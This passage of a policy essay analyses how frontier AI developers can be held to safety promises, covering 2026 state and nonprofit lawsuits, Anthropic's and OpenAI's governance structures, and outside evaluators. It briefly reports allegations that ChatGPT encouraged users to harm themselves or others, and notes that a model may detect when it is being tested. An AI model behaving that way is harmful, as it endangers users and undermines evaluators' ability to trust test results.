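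OpenAI replied to Florida that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI can end the pause whenever it chooses, while the order Florida wants would require an independent party to agree before training resumed. The pause might still persuade the judge that an order is less urgent.

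OpenAI has given a fuller defence in three private lawsuits over the same shooting. It argued that a chatbot is not liable when criminals misuse factual information, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If Florida's courts accepted the second argument, it would weaken the state's defective-design claim but not its claim that OpenAI deceived consumers.

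Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged users to harm themselves or others and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. They want fines, damages and a ban on OpenAI developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that "no system is perfect" and pointed to its protections for young users (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

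The order that the eight states have requested would be hard for a judge to enforce. A court can punish a company for contempt only if the order was clear, and researchers do not agree on how to prove that a model is aligned with human values. Florida's request is easier to apply because a judge can check whether an independent body approved a model, although the judge would still have to decide who was qualified to approve it.

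On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to suspend the training and deployment of the next generation of models until the companies prove that people can control those models, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, they say the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems".

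California's unfair competition law suits a case in which damages would be useless, because it lets private plaintiffs seek injunctions and the return of money the defendant took from them, but not damages. The developers' assets therefore hardly matter. Plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, and the groups say they have had to spend resources on almost daily AI crises. That could be enough, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a medical association could sue after diverting staff time to oppose an insurer's policy.

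The groups will find it harder to show that the companies are acting unlawfully. No statute forbids training a frontier model, and courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021 and overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson. A California judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry's research while Congress and the state legislature debate what to do.

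Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's motion was still pending then. As of the start of December 2026, no court appears to have ordered a developer to stop training.

Both Florida and the nonprofits use the companies' own warnings as evidence. That is fair, since a company that calls its product a threat to humanity should expect someone to ask a court to act. But if candid warnings help plaintiffs win, executives may give fewer of them. Listed companies still have a reason to disclose dangers, because securities law rewards them for it.

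On 29 September, the day after Florida filed its motion, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which they agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The accord sets no penalty and gives no official the power to stop a model. A signatory that ignored it would risk only its reputation, unless it falsely claimed to be complying, which might violate deception law or SB 53.

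### Whether officials could use the power well

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when injurers could not pay for the harm they cause or might never be sued for it. Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after an accident. Frontier AI developers could cause harm they could not pay for and might never be sued for, which favours regulation. But they also know far more about their models than any state does, which favours lawsuits.

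The state laws deal with this lack of knowledge by letting each developer write its own rules, so those rules can be weak. Courts know even less, and in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let federal judges use nuisance law to limit power companies' carbon emissions, partly because an expert agency was better equipped to set the limits. But an official does not need to understand a model fully to stop it when its developer has skipped a promised test, so specific promises are the best place to start.

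Political will has been a greater obstacle so far. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general seek court orders against developers of dangerous models. He then convened the experts whose work led to the milder SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York cut the fines in its original bill by 90% and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models. A power to stop developers is also not credible if officials are unlikely to use it, and they may hesitate to halt a company that employs thousands of people and leads an industry they consider vital.

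Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Florida's motion had been pending for more than six weeks by mid-November, longer than the delay Anthropic later announced for its next model. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but only if someone brings them convincing evidence. If developers needed approval before release, a three-month review would protect the public for those three months, and the delay would hurt the developer instead. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate with inspectors, but slow officials could also hold back safe and useful models.

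Developers that depend on selling their models would gain little by moving abroad, because they would also have to give up customers to escape these laws. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and the EU can close its market to a company based anywhere. Moving would be harder still for OpenAI, which committed to stay in California as part of its restructuring, according to the state's attorney general.

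A single state's court order is easier to escape. Tom's Hardware notes that the Florida law behind the injunction request applies "throughout the state", so OpenAI might develop its models elsewhere, as it largely does already. Market bans also do little to stop a developer that plans to use its best model privately to build better ones before selling anything. To stop that work, a government would need authority over the place where the computers are, and an agreement with other governments if the developer could move them.

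## Company structures and outside inspectors

A developer can try to bind itself without waiting for a legislature or a court, by letting other people choose its directors or letting outsiders watch how it tests its models. Neither step puts money behind its promises. The value of each step depends on what the developer gives up and whether it can take that back.

### Tying one's hands and giving security

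The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can sometimes gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. Schelling applied the same reasoning to corporations, whose legal rights, according to textbooks, include being sued. He wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. On that reasoning, an AI developer too poor to pay damages has lost some of its power to make promises.

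Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim could confess to a crime of his own, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked. Oliver Williamson applied this idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983), where he called the thing handed over a hostage. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should therefore offer the plainer one as a hostage.

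Cash is a poor hostage unless a neutral party holds it, because it is worth as much to the holder as to the giver. Voting power can be a better hostage. For example, the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors holds a share that it cannot sell and that pays nothing, so the trustees cannot get rich by misusing it. A developer's technical secrets are riskier to hand over, since rivals and foreign spies would pay for them.

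These arrangements fail if the company can take back what it pledged. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a longtime critic of Anthropic says the company's employees told him more than a dozen times that its safety policy "binds them to a mast". But in the first version of the policy, Anthropic already reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

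### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and that purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

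The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors from shareholders who want more profit. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. For the same reason, Anthropic's directors would have a good defense if a shareholder sued them over a costly delay. Directors of an ordinary company would often have one too, since they could argue that a disaster would ruin the company.

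But the law allows directors to put safety first without requiring them to. It does not set how much weight they must give each interest, and a court will accept the balance struck by informed directors with no personal stake unless no sensible person could approve of it. A board could release a risky model to keep up with careless rivals and sincerely say that this was best for humanity.

People outside the company cannot challenge that judgment. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe them no duty on account of the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares, which a well-funded safety charity could afford. Most other shareholders would lose money from a delay, so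 they have little reason to demand one. Courts have decided hardly any such lawsuits.

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware's default rule has required only a board proposal and a majority of shareholder votes. Little is known about how the form holds up under pressure, because the publicly traded examples, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic.

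### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the law requires by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust some control of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security and are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says the trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but La Nación reports an important condition on the fourth.

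| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

The company expects its founders to control the nominating committee, and the seventh director cannot lose the seat without that committee's consent. The trust therefore cannot install a majority that the founders oppose, and the founders cannot install their own majority without the trust, because it must nominate the seventh director. If the two sides disagreed, the deciding vote would belong to the seventh director, whom both had accepted and neither could easily remove.

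The trust also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to persuade at least four directors to do so. It does not usually decide whether a model is safe. The Responsible Scaling Policy leaves that decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer.

A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can outvote all other shareholders on most matters. Each founder's ordinary shares carry only about 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

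This arrangement constrains investors but not the founders. It makes a safety promise more credible if the main danger is that shareholders will force the company to break it. It doesn't protect the promise if the founders change their minds, and the company's own leaders dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026, before any public shareholder had a vote.

The founders have a lot of money at stake. Amodei holds about 237 million shares, including options, worth roughly $23 billion at the first-day close. The Tech Portal reports that the founders must wait up to a year to sell, with some exceptions. They have also committed to give away 80% of their wealth. If news of a broken promise cut the share price by 10%, Amodei would lose $2.3 billion on paper, including about $460 million from the fifth he plans to keep. While he cannot sell, his shares are a hostage in Williamson's sense. But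 a long delay could cut the price just as much, so the shares give him a stronger stake in the company's success than in its safety.

### Who can override the trust

Anthropic's 2023 design for the trust already let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this a safeguard for shareholders and explains that the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, cited the same clause as a reason to doubt that the trust could ever defy investors.

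According to the blogger Zvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust after the listing. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits. They receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

Employees would probably protect a safety promise better than outside investors would. They know more about the models, and those with the most votes have promised to give the most away. But they might side with the founders out of loyalty, or because a higher share price would give more money to the charities they have chosen. The trust is supposed to supervise the founders, so an override that needs their support will never be used against them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees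 decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

The founders' control ends only after most of them leave. If the group that holds the special share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The two periods total about 18 months, although the Los Angeles Times puts the total at about three years. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

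The trust would be much stronger after that, because nobody could use the founders' or employees' votes against it. Zvi expects the trust to run the company then, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, as Anthropic expects, the founders will probably still be in charge when the most dangerous decisions come up.

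### OpenAI's Foundation and the 2023 crisis

OpenAI's history is the best evidence of how much formal control matters in a crisis. In November 2023, a nonprofit board with no duty to increase profits controlled the whole company. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The company was then worth more than $80 billion.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay. Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and most of the employees, many of them shareholders, threatened to leave. Altman was back after five days (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*), and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

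The crisis was an imperfect test of a safety promise, because a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. The directors also explained very little in public, so staff had no specific danger to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. More of them might have sided with the board if it could have pointed to a failed safety test.

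OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business, so it formally has more power than Anthropic's trust. It also received about 26% of the business, a stake then worth around $130 billion. This gives it a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees do not have, because a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation $13 billion it could have spent on good causes.

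The Foundation's independence is also limited because nearly all its directors sat on the business's board when the reorganisation took effect. To block a release they had approved as directors of the business, they would have to overrule themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of its safety committee, would not be directors of the business.

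The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release, a power that OpenAI confirmed in its commitments to two state attorneys general. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the business's board meetings as an observer. In 2025, he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the committee intervenes, or whether it ever has.

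The committee's narrow power may still be more useful than the old board's broad one. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened to destroy the company, so the directors could not see it through. Halting one model for two months would annoy staff and cost money, but few people would resign over it, so the committee can credibly threaten to do it.

After the crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei, as Israel said, because it has less power than OpenAI's board had. If it tried to force the founders out by replacing directors, it would face the same pressures as that board. Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Their shares generally carry no votes, but either company could offer jobs to Anthropic's researchers, as Microsoft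 did to OpenAI's.

### Letting inspectors in

A developer can also give up some of its secrecy. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Most outside testers see a model only briefly before its release. An embedded evaluator could spend months watching the developer train and use its models, including those it never sells.

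As of the start of December 2026, neither company appears to have published a contract with an embedded evaluator or a report by one. Anthropic's most detailed public rules for outsiders are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect two months before the pledge. They cover reviewers of its risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months.

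Those reviewers get good access to the company's reasoning. Anthropic promises to show them the whole report, except what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and it expects to answer their questions. But reading a report mainly shows reviewers what the company chose to write, whereas an embedded evaluator could check the test records directly.

The rules on independence are fairly strict. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve its choice. Reviewers publish their findings, normally within 30 days, and may criticise the company freely as long as they don't disclose its confidential information.

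Outside reviewers cannot delay a release. A report covers models that are already in use, so if a model is released just after one report, the next could come six months later and the reviewers' comments a month after that. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether its decisions were safe.

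### Why detection is not a penalty

Outside inspectors make it more likely that someone will notice when a developer breaks a safety commitment. But if the breach injured nobody, the developer has no damages to pay, so inspection deters breaches only through the threat of other losses, such as losing customers and staff.

Suppose a developer would gain $3 billion by skipping promised tests, and that no court would award damages.

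| Arrangement | Chance the breach becomes public | Loss if it does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 10% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Inspector reports only to the managers | 10% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Inspector publishes | 80% | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Inspector publishes, but few customers care | 80% | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| The same, with a $3 billion bond forfeited for a breach | 80% | $4 billion | $3.2 billion |

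Only the third and fifth arrangements would deter the developer. An inspector who reports privately to the managers who skipped the tests adds nothing, because they already know. Publishing the findings helps a great deal if customers and staff would punish the company, but very little otherwise.

An inspector's report could also prompt someone else to impose a penalty. Anthropic's trust could cite it as a reason to replace directors. A state attorney general could use it to show that the company had departed from its published framework, though the fine would be small. If the developer agreed not to release a model until the evaluator had signed a report, it would also have to break that agreement openly to profit from skipping the tests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given an embedded evaluator such a veto.

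Whoever pays the inspector may influence the result. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

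The experiment is encouraging about independent inspection, but it doesn't show that honest reports alone would have changed the plants' behaviour, because a regulator could already cut off their power or close them. Measuring smoke is also easier than evaluating a model that may detect when it is being tested. The main lesson for AI is that a developer should not be able to choose, pay and dismiss its own evaluator. Anthropic's rule that the trust must approve the company's reviewers partly prevents this.

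### The case for keeping discretion

A developer that makes its commitments too rigid may be unable to correct a mistake. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. A developer that commits to today's tests could end up withholding a harmless model next year or releasing a dangerous one.

Whether a rigid rule is better depends on how often it would be right and how far people can trust the developer without it. Suppose a rule would delay every model that reached a certain score. Delaying a dangerous model prevents $5 billion of harm on average, while delaying a safe one costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits. If 60% of these models are dangerous, the rule is worth $2.2 billion per model on average. A developer free to choose would never delay a safe model, but it might give in to temptation and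 release a dangerous one. It would do better than the rule only if it held back at least 73% of the dangerous models.

If only 30% of the models are dangerous, the rule is worth just $100 million per model, and a developer using its own discretion would do better than the rule even if it held back only 7% of the dangerous ones. So discretion makes sense where nobody knows how to write a good rule, as with the general question of whether a model shares human aims. It makes less sense for promises that are easy to state and unlikely to be mistaken, such as finishing a named test before release or waiting 14 days before using a new model to build its successor.

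Someone other than the developer could hold the power to make exceptions. Anthropic's board must consult the trust before changing the safety policy, but it can go ahead if the trust objects. If the board needed the trust's consent to weaken a promise, the company could still get out of a rule that had turned out badly by persuading the five trustees, who would gain nothing from the release. Embedded evaluators could give the trustees the technical help they would need to judge the request. The founders and employees would also have to give up their power to overrule the trust on that question. Otherwise, the consent requirement would offer little protection when a promise became expensive to keep.
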